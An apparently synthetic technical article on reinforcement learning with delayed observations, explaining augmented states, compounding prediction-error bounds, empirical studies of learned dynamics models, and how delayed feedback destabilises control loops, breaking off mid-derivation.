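# Compounding prediction errors in reinforcement learning agents with delayed observations, and how they lead to unsafe actions

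## Why an agent with delayed observations has to predict the present

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to control a system such as a vehicle, a robot arm or an insulin pump. Most of the theory assumes that the agent observes the system's current state when it acts. In physical systems, measurements arrive late, so the agent has to estimate the current state from old data. The estimate contains errors, which can grow over the length of the delay. As a result, an action that would be safe in the estimated state can cause a collision or a fall in the real one.

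### Agents, states and returns

An agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which for a car might comprise its own position, speed and heading and those of the cars around it. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns to each state the probabilities of the possible actions. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

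$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Training adjusts the policy so that the expected return rises.

The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Its central assumption, the Markov property, is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A thrown ball's position is not a Markov state, because the ball could be rising or falling, but its position and velocity together are, at least if air and spin do not matter. When the property holds, an agent can decide from the current state alone.

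### Where the delay comes from

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) distinguishes three delays. Observation delay is the time between a state occurring and the agent receiving it, typically caused by sensor processing and network latency. Inference delay is the time the agent needs to compute an action. Even a tiny inference delay can matter. *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han et al., 2024) gives the example of a tokamak, a fusion reactor whose plasma changes on a scale of 0.1 ms, while a neural network may take 1 ms to produce its output. Execution delay is the time between the agent issuing a command and the command taking effect, as when a controller steers a flying robot over WiFi.

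Usually, only the sum of the three delays matters for choosing an action. The agent needs to know how many of its earlier actions take effect between the last state it has observed and the state in which its new action will take effect. If its camera is three steps late, there are three such actions. There are also three if the camera has no delay but the motor responds three steps late, because three commands are already in the queue. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that reviews the field, states this equivalence for constant delays and credits it to *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003).

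Observation and action delays are equivalent only under certain conditions. If computing an action takes longer than one time step, a new observation arrives before the agent has settled on its previous action, leaving a gap in its record of its own actions. Liotet therefore assumes that inference fits within a step. Rewards also have to arrive with the states they belong to, because an immediate reward would leak information about a present state that the agent is not supposed to know. Wang and colleagues claim that the equivalence also holds for varying delays, but their proof pairs each time step with one command, and random delays can make two commands land on the same step. The result is therefore more secure for constant delays. Lee and colleagues show that if a random delay has a known maximum, the agent can make it constant by holding every observation until it reaches that age. A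 single number Δ, counted in time steps and treated as an observation delay, can then represent the whole lag.

Delayed reward is a different problem from delayed observation. A chess program that learns only at the end of a game whether it has won must work out which moves deserve the credit, but it sees the current board at every move. An agent whose rewards merely arrive late can also see the current state. Late rewards slow learning, but Liotet notes that they hardly reduce final performance once the agent can match them to the right actions. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) tested two learning algorithms in simulated control tasks with delayed observations, actions and rewards. Both algorithms tolerated delayed rewards better than delayed observations or actions, which did similar damage, as expected from their equivalence.

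### What the agent knows at each step

Take a robot that acts every 50 ms and receives its sensor data 150 ms late, so that Δ = 3. Five consecutive steps look like this:

| Time step | Present state (hidden) | Last observed state | Pending actions | Action chosen now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $s_4$ | $s_1$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | $a_4$ |
| 5 | $s_5$ | $s_2$ | $a_2, a_3, a_4$ | $a_5$ |
| 6 | $s_6$ | $s_3$ | $a_3, a_4, a_5$ | $a_6$ |
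| 7 | $s_7$ | $s_4$ | $a_4, a_5, a_6$ | $a_7$ |
| 8 | $s_8$ | $s_5$ | $a_5, a_6, a_7$ | $a_8$ |

The pending actions are those the agent has issued during the delay window, the Δ steps between the last observed state and the present. The agent has not yet observed their effects. For example, action $a_4$ first affects state $s_5$, which the agent observes at step 8. By then the agent has issued three more actions without knowing whether $a_4$ had the intended effect.

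An agent that treats its last observed state as the current one can choose an unsafe action. Suppose a robot drives along a raised track with numbered cells and falls off if it enters cell 9. Its last observation puts it in cell 5. If the three pending actions are all "forward", it is now probably in cell 8, and another forward command is likely to send it over the edge. If they are all "backward", it is near cell 2, with plenty of room. A policy that is given only "cell 5" has to respond the same way in both cases. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) describes the underlying mismatch, in which the policy works from a past state while the present state determines the transition and the reward.

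The old state also lacks the Markov property. The probabilities of the next observation, $s_{t-\Delta+1}$, depend on the action $a_{t-\Delta}$, which the old state does not include. Liotet shows that a policy restricted to the last observed state faces a partially observable MDP, where the agent sees only part of the information it needs. Such problems can be much harder to solve. When Wang and colleagues applied unmodified standard algorithms to four simulated walking and running robots, a single step of delay cut performance substantially, and the algorithms failed almost completely once the delay exceeded four steps.

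The remedy is to put the missing actions back. The augmented state joins the last observed state to the pending actions:

$$x_t = (s_k,\, a_k,\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}) \quad \text{with } k = t-\Delta$$

The augmented state $x_t$, which consists of the last observed state $s_{t-\Delta}$ and the list of pending actions, is Markov because the distribution of $x_{t+1}$ depends only on $x_t$ and the new action $a_t$. At each step, the observed state advances under the ordinary transition probability $p(s_{t-\Delta+1} \mid s_{t-\Delta}, a_{t-\Delta})$, the oldest pending action drops off the list, and $a_t$ is added to the end. The delayed problem therefore becomes an ordinary MDP with a larger set of states. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) stresses that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the delayed problem.

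Wang and colleagues measured how much it helps to include past actions in the agent's input. They trained agents under a delay of four steps and varied only the number of past actions, scoring each agent as a percentage of what a standard algorithm reaches without delay. The average score was 47.6% with no past actions, 84.3% with two, 80.3% with four and 55.0% with twelve. The difference between two and four is well within the spread of the results. The drop at twelve fits the theory that actions from before the delay window are redundant, though they still make the input harder to learn from.

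The number of augmented states is also a problem because it grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible actions and a delay of ten steps, each ordinary state corresponds to nearly ten million augmented states. Many methods therefore compress the augmented state into an estimate of the present state.

The complete form of that estimate is the belief, the probability distribution over the present state given the augmented state. It follows from chaining the transition probabilities, one for each pending action, and summing over all the intermediate states that the system may have passed through:

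$$b_\Delta(s_t \mid x_t) = \int \prod_{i=t-\Delta}^{t-1} p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)\; ds_{t-\Delta+1} \cdots ds_{t-1}$$

On the track, the integral is a short sum. Suppose each forward command moves the robot one cell with probability 0.9, and the wheels slip and it stays put with probability 0.1. If the robot starts in cell 5, the first pending action puts it in cell 6 with probability 0.9. After the second, it is in cell 7 with probability 0.81, cell 6 with 0.18 and cell 5 with 0.01. After the third, the belief is 0.729 for cell 8, 0.243 for cell 7, 0.027 for cell 6 and 0.001 for cell 5. A fourth forward command would tip the robot off the track with a probability of about 66 per cent (0.729 × 0.9), although the latest sensor reading shows it four cells from the edge.

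An agent can also learn its policy directly from the augmented state, without computing a belief. It then has to learn how each sequence of pending actions changes each old state, so the policy still makes the prediction implicitly. This approach has a theoretical advantage. Liotet constructs an MDP with a two-step delay in which the agent can reach the same belief, a 50% chance of being in each of two states, by two different routes. On one route, the next observation reveals which state it was. On the other, that information arrives a step later, too late for the next choice. Only the augmented state distinguishes these routes, so the best policy using it earns 13.75 on average, compared with 12.5 for the best policy using only the belief.

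### What a longer delay costs

It seems obvious that more delay cannot help, but Liotet found no proof in the literature and supplied one. If $J^*_{\Delta}$ is the best expected return that any policy can reach under delay Δ, then

$$\Delta_1 < \Delta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; J^*_{\Delta_2} \le J^*_{\Delta_1}$$

The idea of the proof is that an agent with the shorter delay can always ignore its newer observations and act as the best agent with the longer delay would, so it can do at least as well.

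The theorem requires the delayed and undelayed processes to have the same distribution of first states and first actions. This condition matters because some actions have to be chosen before the first observation arrives. Liotet describes an agent that is rewarded for speed and can only accelerate. With a delay, it has already accelerated several times before it takes control, so it starts faster and collects more reward than the same agent without a delay.

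The theorem allows for cases where delay does not reduce the best achievable return. In a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one possible outcome, an agent with a perfect model can compute the present state exactly and lose nothing. The loss in the best achievable return comes from chance events inside the delay window, which no model can predict. Real agents lose further return, even in deterministic environments, because the models they learn from data are slightly wrong.

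### Low return and unsafe behaviour

Return is the standard measure in this literature, but it does not measure safety. For example, a robot that stands still has a poor return but may be safe. A safety specification defines unsafe states that a system must never enter, such as two vehicles in contact, a robot off its track, or a patient's blood glucose below a dangerous level. Behaviour is unsafe if it reaches one of these states.

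An agent can earn a higher return and still be less safe. Suppose one delivery robot earns 10 points an hour but falls off its track once in a thousand hours, while a slower one earns 6 points an hour and never falls. If the first robot loses 100 points for a fall, it still averages 9.9 points an hour, and training will favor it. Only a penalty above 4,000 points would reverse the order. Designers can build safety into the reward this way, but the result then depends on the size of the penalty, and because return is still an average, many good hours can outweigh one accident.

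A fall in return under delay, like those Wang and colleagues report, does not by itself show that an agent is dangerous. A simulated walker that scores half its normal return may have fallen over, or it may only have walked slowly. Alves Neto's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, does link poor performance to danger, reporting that agents trained without regard to delay often learn slowly, oscillate and explore unsafely.

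### From a small error to a violation

The path from a late observation to an unsafe state begins with the agent's model, which it has to learn because it seldom has the true transition probabilities. The learned model makes a small error (at most ε) when it predicts one step ahead, even from a correct state. To estimate the present, many agents apply the model Δ times, feeding each prediction into the next, so the errors compound. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) identifies this as the main weakness of such methods. Suppose the robot's model puts the chance of a successful move at 0.7 instead of 0.9. Its error is 0.2 after one step. After three pending forward commands, it gives cell 8 a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.73, an error of 0.39.

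The agent then chooses an action based on that estimate. The action changes the real state and becomes one of the pending actions used to compute the next estimate, so the error affects the situations the agent faces later. Whether the error causes harm depends on how close the real state is to an unsafe one. Near the end of the track, the faulty model predicts a 24 per cent chance that another forward command will end in a fall, but the real chance is 66 per cent. The observation showing that the robot was in cell 8 arrives three steps later, when the robot may already have fallen.

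## How a small prediction error grows during the delay

In recursive forecasting, an agent estimates the present state by applying a learned one-step model Δ times. Only the first prediction starts from an observed state, and each later one starts from the previous prediction, which is already slightly wrong. The agent starts again from a newer observation at each time step, so the chain never exceeds Δ predictions. The final error depends on the model's accuracy and on whether the system pushes nearby states apart or pulls them together.

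### Deriving the bound

Suppose for now that the system is deterministic, so that $s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k)$, and call the learned model $\hat f$. The derivation needs two numbers. One is the limit ε on the model's one-step error:

$$\|\hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The other is the Lipschitz constant L, the most by which one step of the real dynamics can stretch the distance between two states under the same action:

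$$\|f(s,a) - f(s',a)\| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

If the Lipschitz constant L is 1.1, a single step can widen the gap between two states by at most 10 per cent. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the example of a robot on a grid with obstacles, where L is 2. If two robots stand in neighbouring cells and both try to move the same way, a wall can stop one while the other moves on, widening the gap between them from one cell to two.

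Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k predictions. If the last observation is accurate, e(0) = 0. At the next prediction the model starts from the predicted state $\hat s_k$, while the real system moves on from $s_k$. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, split the new error by inserting $f(\hat s_k, a_k)$, the state that the real system would have reached from the predicted one:

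$$e(k+1) \le \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(\hat s_k, a_k)\|}_{\text{new model error, at most } \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\|}_{\text{old error, stretched by at most } L}$$

This gives the recursion

$$e(k+1) \le L\,e(k) + \varepsilon$$

Starting from zero, the error is at most ε after one prediction, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. The dynamics have stretched the error of the first prediction at every later step, while the error of the last prediction is still fresh. After Δ predictions the terms form a geometric series:

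$$e(\Delta) \le \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{\Delta-1} L^i = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\,\dfrac{L^\Delta - 1}{L - 1} & \text{if } L \ne 1 \\[2ex] \Delta\,\varepsilon & \text{if } L = 1 \end{cases}$$

With a one-step error of ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| Lipschitz constant | Δ = 8 | Δ = 32 | Δ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.11 | 2.0 | about 20,000 |

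When L is below 1, the error levels off. With L = 0.9, each step removes at least a tenth of the old error and adds at most 0.01, and the two balance at 0.1, or ε/(1 − L) in general. The error can't exceed that value, however long the delay. When L is 1, old errors neither shrink nor grow, so they add up. When L is above 1, the oldest errors contribute the most and the bound grows exponentially. A pole balanced on a cart behaves this way because it falls faster the further it leans.

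At a delay of eight steps the three systems hardly differ, so it is hard to predict the error at a long delay from a test at a short one. L also determines how much a better model helps. Suppose a task can tolerate an error of 1. With L = 1, the bound permits a delay of 100 steps, and halving ε to 0.005 doubles that to 200. With L = 1.1, the bound permits 25 steps. Halving ε raises this only to 31, and halving ε again raises it only to 38.

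### Why the bound can be far too high

An error of 20,000 makes no physical sense for most systems. If the state is a position on a track, scaled to run from 0 to 1, a prediction that stays on the track can be wrong by at most 1. With L = 1.1, the bound exceeds 1 from step 26 onward and is therefore uninformative.

The figure is so large because the derivation assumes the worst at every step. It uses the largest model error over all states and actions, and the largest factor by which nearby states move apart. But a pendulum that pushes states apart near the top of its swing can pull them together near the bottom. The derivation also assumes that each new error points in the direction in which the earlier ones are growing, although in practice some errors cancel.

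Asadi and colleagues show, though, that the formula is tight for deterministic linear models, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, take the system x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), where u is the action, and a model whose one-step predictions are always 0.01 too high. After 128 predictions, the error actually reaches 19,873. This system has no end stops, so its state can also grow without limit.

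Some systems have no finite L. A robot's foot that is just above the ground keeps swinging, while one that has just touched it stops, so two almost identical states can lead to very different next ones. A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such contacts among the conditions that make long chains of prediction brittle. It also describes several remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

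When a system involves chance, the prediction is a probability distribution, so the error in the recursion must be measured as a distance between distributions. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They reject the more familiar total variation distance because it equals its maximum, 1, for any two distributions that do not overlap, whether they are a millimetre or a kilometre apart. With the Wasserstein distance, they obtain the same sum as above for any fixed sequence of actions, including the pending actions.

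In the track example, the robot's model uses 0.7 instead of 0.9 as the chance of a successful forward move, so after one command the predicted average position is 0.2 cells too far back. After three commands, the true average is 7.7 and the predicted average is 7.1. The Wasserstein distance between the two beliefs is therefore 0.6 cells, three times the one-step error. L is 1 on the open track because two robots that make the same move stay the same distance apart, and the linear bound is exact in this case.

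### Error that better models cannot remove

The derivation assumed a perfect last observation and no chance events. Dropping those assumptions leaves three separate sources of error: the model, the sensor and random disturbances. A simple system with a single number as its state makes it possible to compare them:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

Here u(t) is the agent's action and w(t) is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that is independent from step to step and has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Without action, a displacement from zero grows by 20 per cent at each step.

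Suppose the agent knows this equation exactly and has a perfect measurement of x(t − Δ). Its best prediction sets all the unknown disturbances to zero. The error is then the sum of the disturbances that have struck during the delay window, each amplified since it occurred:

$$x(t) - \hat x(t) = w(t-1) + 1.2\,w(t-2) + \dots + 1.2^{\Delta-1}\,w(t-\Delta)$$

For independent disturbances the variances add, so the standard deviation of the error is

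$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta-1} 1.2^{2i}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1.44^\Delta - 1}{0.44}}$$

This is about 3.4σ after five steps and 9.2σ after ten. Doubling the delay therefore makes the error of a perfect model 2.7 times as large. A learned model adds its own error, and a sensor error η in the last observation grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step:

| Source of error | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
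|---|---|---|
| Model that is always too high by ε | 7.4ε | 26.0ε |
| Last observation wrong by η | 2.5η | 6.2η |
| Random disturbance with standard deviation σ | 3.4σ | 9.2σ |

For the same one-step size, a constant model error adds more to the prediction error than random disturbances do, because it always pushes the same way while gusts partly cancel out. More training data can reduce the model error, and a better sensor can reduce η, but neither reduces the error from disturbances in the last row of the table. Those disturbances have already happened, but no evidence of them has reached the agent, so only a shorter delay would help. For a given delay, this part of the uncertainty is irreducible and sets a minimum error for every prediction method, including direct forecasting, which estimates the present in a single prediction.

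An agent with a perfect model can at least know how large this uncertainty is. Its belief would be a distribution with a standard deviation of 9.2σ, and the agent could stay far enough from danger to allow for that spread. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) illustrates this uncertainty with an agent that controls a simulated robot arm from late camera images and reconstructs the current image from its belief. The reconstructions are sharp when delays are short but blur when they are longer, because the belief spreads over many neighbouring states.

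### When predictions leave the training data

The bound treats ε as a constant, but in practice the one-step error depends on the state the model predicts from. Engineers usually train a one-step model on recorded transitions, so each training input is a real state. In recursive forecasting, the model uses its own outputs as inputs from the second prediction onwards. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of learned models for quadrotors, describes how the accumulated error shifts each new input away from the true trajectory. A predicted state may even be impossible, with a foot below the floor or joint speeds that do not match the joint movements, and the training data contain nothing similar.

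A small change to the recursion shows how much this can matter. Suppose the one-step error is ε at real states and rises by c for every unit of distance from them. Then

$$e(k+1) \le L\,e(k) + \varepsilon + c\,e(k) = (L + c)\,e(k) + \varepsilon$$

so unfamiliar inputs have the same effect as a more unstable system. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, the bound at 32 steps rises from 0.32 to 2.0, although neither the physical system nor the model's accuracy on recorded data has changed.

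*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) shows the same problem with a different derivation of the recursion. Its proof uses the model's prediction from the true state as the intermediate term, whereas Li and colleagues use the real system's response to the predicted state. The new model error then arises at a real state, where the model is most accurate, but the stretching factor is the Lipschitz constant of the model instead of that of the real system. One-step training does not directly limit this constant. A neural network can fit every recorded transition closely and still amplify small deviations from the recorded states, even if the physical system would damp those deviations. Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound holds with the smaller of the two constants, provided the model's one-step error is at most ε at every state, and they recommend limiting the model's constant during training.

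### What researchers have measured

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) conducted the main early study of how these errors grow, *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. They trained neural networks to predict one step ahead, then applied them recursively to recorded action sequences and measured the mean squared error at each step. An agent with delayed observations makes the same kind of recursive prediction, since it also knows which actions it took.

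Lambert and colleagues isolated the effect of the dynamics by building artificial linear systems with three state variables and setting the poles of each system to a chosen value ρ. In the long run, a small displacement dies out if the poles' magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The single-number system above has a pole of 1.2. The researchers trained each model on 100 trajectories and tested it on 100 others.

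In stable systems, the error changed briefly at first and then settled, rather than growing exponentially. For poles below 0.25, the exact value made little difference, but accuracy deteriorated quickly as the poles approached 1. For poles above 1, the error diverged too fast to compute or plot, so the study has no curve for the case where theory predicts exponential growth.

The Lipschitz bound can greatly overestimate the error in these systems. Lambert and colleagues drew the couplings between the state variables at random from −1 to 1. With poles at 0.5, a single step can then stretch the largest coordinate of a gap by a factor of up to 2.5. The bound applies this worst case (L = 2.5) to every step, so it reaches about 1,000ε after eight steps. The real error levels off because the stretching is temporary, and with poles at 0.5, repeated steps eventually shrink every gap.

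Lambert and colleagues then varied other properties of the system. More random noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. This matches the formula for the single-number system, where σ scales the error by the same factor at every Δ. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on growth as long as the strength of the dynamics stayed the same. The effect of each action mattered more. The team had redrawn this effect at random for every trajectory, so no model could learn it, and the error fell about a hundredfold when they set the actions to zero.

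An error can stop growing simply because the prediction no longer contains any information about the state. In most of the experiments, the predictions were already useless for control by the time the error levelled off. On the linear systems, always predicting zero did about as well as the neural network.

The study also used data from two real robots, a 27-gram quadrotor and a four-legged walker. On the quadrotor, models trained on data at a lower control frequency predicted more accurately over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. This matters for delays because a lag of 160 ms is eight steps at 50 Hz but only four at 25 Hz, and each extra step is another chance for model error.

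Lambert and colleagues concluded that the dynamics of the system matter more than the type or training of the model. Newer measurements give better support to the claim that the dynamics matter than to the claim that the model matters less. Li and colleagues tested MoSim, a one-step model with built-in knowledge of rigid-body physics, on four simulated robots. With random actions, its mean squared error on Cheetah, a two-legged runner, was 0.05 after one step, 0.23 after 16, 0.32 after 100 and 0.32 after 200. On Walker, the error was 0.07 after one step, 1.8 after 16 and 15.4 after 100, and by step 200 the prediction had become numerically unstable.

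Cheetah's results were worse when Li and colleagues trained and tested the model on data from a skilled running policy, mixed with short random stretches. The error rose from 0.28 at one step to 11.0 at 100, and the prediction broke down before 200. The robot was the same but moved through different states, so a single L or a single set of poles does not characterise a legged robot. The error can also grow fastest in the kind of motion that training aims for.

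Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, kept the robot fixed and varied the training. The data came from a simulated ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints and a control rate of 50 Hz. Some models learned only to predict one step ahead from recorded states. Others had to predict several steps in a row from their own outputs, so that training also penalised the way they handled their own errors. Singh compared a one-step version with an eight-step version on recordings that neither had seen:

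| Prediction length | Error of the one-step version relative to the eight-step version |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.02 s) | 0.86 |
| 24 steps (0.48 s) | 1.8 |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 2.6 |
| 368 steps (7.4 s) | 5.4 |

The model trained one step ahead was more accurate over one step but less accurate over anything longer. To find out why, Singh started two copies of each model from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands and measured how fast they drifted apart. In models trained one step ahead, the gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or about 84 per cent each second. In those trained on eight steps, it shrank by about 35 per cent each second. All the models had learned from the same walking data, so the difference came from the models rather than the robot. The factor by which the gap changes is the model's own stretching factor, and training on eight steps had moved it below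 the threshold at which errors grow.

Singh also compared the predictions with a simple guess that nothing has changed since the last observation. A related kind of model, which was trained on longer sequences but always with the true previous state as input, became less accurate than this guess at step 29, after about 0.6 seconds. Beyond that delay, an agent would have estimated the state more accurately by using its old observation than by using the model.

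A prediction can be poor even when the gap shrinks. Among 17 models that did worse than the no-change guess at 100 steps, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below. This can happen because, when L is below 1, the error in the recursion settles at ε/(1 − L), which is large if ε is large. The robot developers' released model showed the opposite pattern, with a growing gap but low errors, though it had learned from far more data and may have seen the test recordings. Singh's results come from a single-author preprint on one simulated robot with one gait, so they show that training can reverse the growth of errors but not how often it will.

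*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result on the same type of robot. Two models predicted the joint angles to within about 0.03 radians up to 32 steps, the longest horizon in their training. After that, one diverged, and by step 96 its predicted robot had collapsed. The other, which had trained with rollouts of varying length, was still within about 0.08 radians at step 160. The comparison covers only one recorded segment, but it illustrates how a model can be accurate up to one delay and still fail at a longer one.

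The length of the test should therefore match the delay. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) found that long predictions without measurements can rank models misleadingly if the models will receive regular corrections in use. An agent with delayed observations receives a correction at every step, always Δ steps old, so the test should measure the error after Δ predictions from a real state. One-step accuracy is a poor substitute. Across 97 models in Singh's study, the error at one step had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the error at 100 steps, while the error at eight steps had a correlation of 0.84.

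### From state error to lost return

A wrong state estimate matters to the agent only through the actions that follow from it. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* contains a theorem that converts the state error into lost return. In the notation used here, for a constant delay, it reads

$$|I_{\text{recursive}}| \le |I_{\text{true}}| + L_V\,\frac{1 - L^\Delta}{1 - L}\,\varepsilon$$

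The left side is the difference in performance between a policy without delay and a delayed policy that relies on recursive forecasting. $I_{\text{true}}$ is the difference that would remain if the agent had the true belief, so it includes the loss from irreducible uncertainty. The last term is the loss from the imperfect model, which is the compounding error derived above multiplied by $L_V$, an upper bound on how much the expected return can change per unit of distance between two states. If $L_V$ is 10 points per unit and ε is 0.01, a delay of 32 steps can add up to 3.2 points of loss with L = 1 and up to 20 points with L = 1.1.

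The theorem rests on three assumptions. The transition probabilities must have a finite Lipschitz constant, which hard contacts can violate. The one-step error must stay below ε at every state and action, including the unfamiliar states that recursive forecasting can reach. Finally, the expected return must change smoothly with the state, which requires a policy that changes its actions smoothly. A controller that brakes fully below a certain distance and not at all above it does not meet this condition.

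The paper concludes that compounding errors grow exponentially with the delay. The theorem supports this only for the upper bound, and only when L is above 1. When L is below 1, the bound levels off. The paper's measurements of return can't show whether the errors grow exponentially either, because the older recursive methods already did badly at the shortest delay. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is a standard agent without delay, one of these methods, DATS, scored 0.41, 0.07 and 0.08 on the Hopper robot at delays of 8, 32 and 128 steps. Another, D-Dreamer, never scored above 0.15 on any of the three main robots at these delays. Once an agent performs little better than chance, further growth in its prediction error can barely lower its return.

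The theorem also limits only the loss of expected return, so it does not directly guarantee safety. On the robot's track, a belief that is wrong by 0.6 cells is harmless in the middle and dangerous at the edge, and the bound does not reflect that difference even when falling is penalized. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, the expected return can differ by about 100 points between the last safe cell and the next one, so $L_V$ must be at least about 100 per cell. The bound then allows a loss of 60 points for the same error anywhere on the track, even where the robot is in no danger.

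## How the feedback loop amplifies the error

The error bounds so far treat the pending actions as given. In practice, the agent chooses them based on its own faulty estimates, which creates a feedback loop. With a delay, this loop can become unstable even if each one-step prediction is nearly right.

Suppose a gust of wind pushes a robot off course at step 10, and observations arrive three steps late. At steps 10, 11 and 12, the agent issues actions suited to a robot that is still on course. At step 13, it learns of the push. The new observation corrects the agent's estimate immediately, because the next forecast starts from the true position at step 10. But the gust and the three unsuitable actions have already moved the robot. The agent must take further actions to bring it back, and it can't check their effect for another three steps.

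### Acting on the last observation

The single-number system from the previous section is enough to show when such mistakes die out and when they grow:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$$

The agent should keep x at zero. The simplest rule pushes against the last observed displacement, with a strength k called the gain:

$$u(t) = -k\,x(t-\Delta)$$

The loop is stable if every displacement decays to zero. Without delay, the two equations combine to x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t), so the loop is stable when 1.2 − k is between −1 and 1, which requires a gain k between 0.2 and 2.2. A gain of 1.2 is ideal because it removes any displacement in one step.

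With a delay, the next state depends on the present state and an older one. Kuruklis published the exact stability conditions for this type of equation in 1994, and Değer and Bolat (2017) restate them. For the system above they give these ranges:

| Delay Δ | Gains that stabilise the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
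| 5 or more | none |

The lower limit stays at 0.2 because a weaker push can't keep up with growth of 20 per cent per step. The upper limit falls because a strong push based on old data overshoots. One of Kuruklis's conditions requires a growth factor below (Δ + 1)/Δ. That ratio is 1.25 at four steps and exactly 1.2 at five, where the range disappears.

Delay is easier to handle in a system that does not grow by itself. If the factor is 1 instead of 1.2, as for a robot that stays where it is until it receives a command, the gain only has to be above zero and below 2cos(Δπ/(2Δ + 1)). Matsunaga gives this result in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*. The upper limit falls from 1 at one step of delay to about 0.15 at ten, but it never reaches zero. The agent can therefore always cope with a longer delay by making smaller corrections, whereas in an unstable system, corrections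 that are too small let the displacement keep growing.

The ideal gain of 1.2 is already too high at one step of delay. Suppose the system is at rest until a gust moves it to x = 1 at step 0:

| Step | True state | Observed state (one step old) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.20 | −1.44 |
| 3 | −1.15 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| 4 | −1.67 | −1.15 | 1.38 |
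| 5 | −0.62 | −1.67 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.26 | −0.62 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 2.26 | 1.26 | −1.51 |

The action at step 1 is almost right and brings the state down to 0.24. At step 2, however, the agent receives the state from before that correction and corrects the same displacement again. This second push takes the true state to −1.15 at step 3, but the observation is still slightly positive, so the agent pushes further in the wrong direction. The agent begins to push back at step 4 but again continues too long, and the state crosses zero faster than before. The successive peaks are 1.20, −1.67, 2.26 and −2.96. The sensor is perfect and there is no further wind, so the agent's own corrections cause the whole oscillation.

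### Prediction with a slightly wrong model

This agent fails because it ignores its pending actions. In 1957 Otto Smith proposed a controller that accounts for them. It runs a model of the system alongside the real one, acts on the model's undelayed output, and corrects that output with the late measurements. The original Smith predictor suits stable systems. On an unstable system, its model drifts from the real one without limit because it keeps running from its original starting point. Later versions, called predictor feedback, avoid this with recursive forecasting, which restarts from the newest measurement at every step.

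For the single-number system and a model with growth factor m, the forecast is

$$\hat x(t) = m^{\Delta} x(t-\Delta) + \sum_{j=1}^{\Delta} m^{\,j-1}\, u(t-j)$$

and the agent applies the ideal gain to it, u(t) = −1.2 x̂(t). If m is exactly 1.2, the loop is stable at every delay. A gust of size 1 still goes unobserved for Δ steps, so with Δ = 6 the displacement grows to 3.0, but then a single action removes it.

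Now suppose the model has learned a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.2. Its one-step prediction is too low by 0.1x, about 8 per cent of the state that growth alone would produce. Without delay, this has no effect, because the agent acts on the measurement itself. With delay, the model misses 0.1x at every step of the window and multiplies each earlier miss by 1.1 as it rolls forward. The forecast error is therefore

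$$x(t) - \hat x(t) = 0.1\,\big[x(t-1) + 1.1\,x(t-2) + \dots + 1.1^{\Delta-1} x(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Because the gain of 1.2 exactly matches the true growth, the action cancels everything except the forecast error. The next state is 1.2 times that error:

$$x(t+1) = 0.12\,\big[x(t-1) + 1.1\,x(t-2) + \dots + 1.1^{\Delta-1} x(t-\Delta)\big]$$

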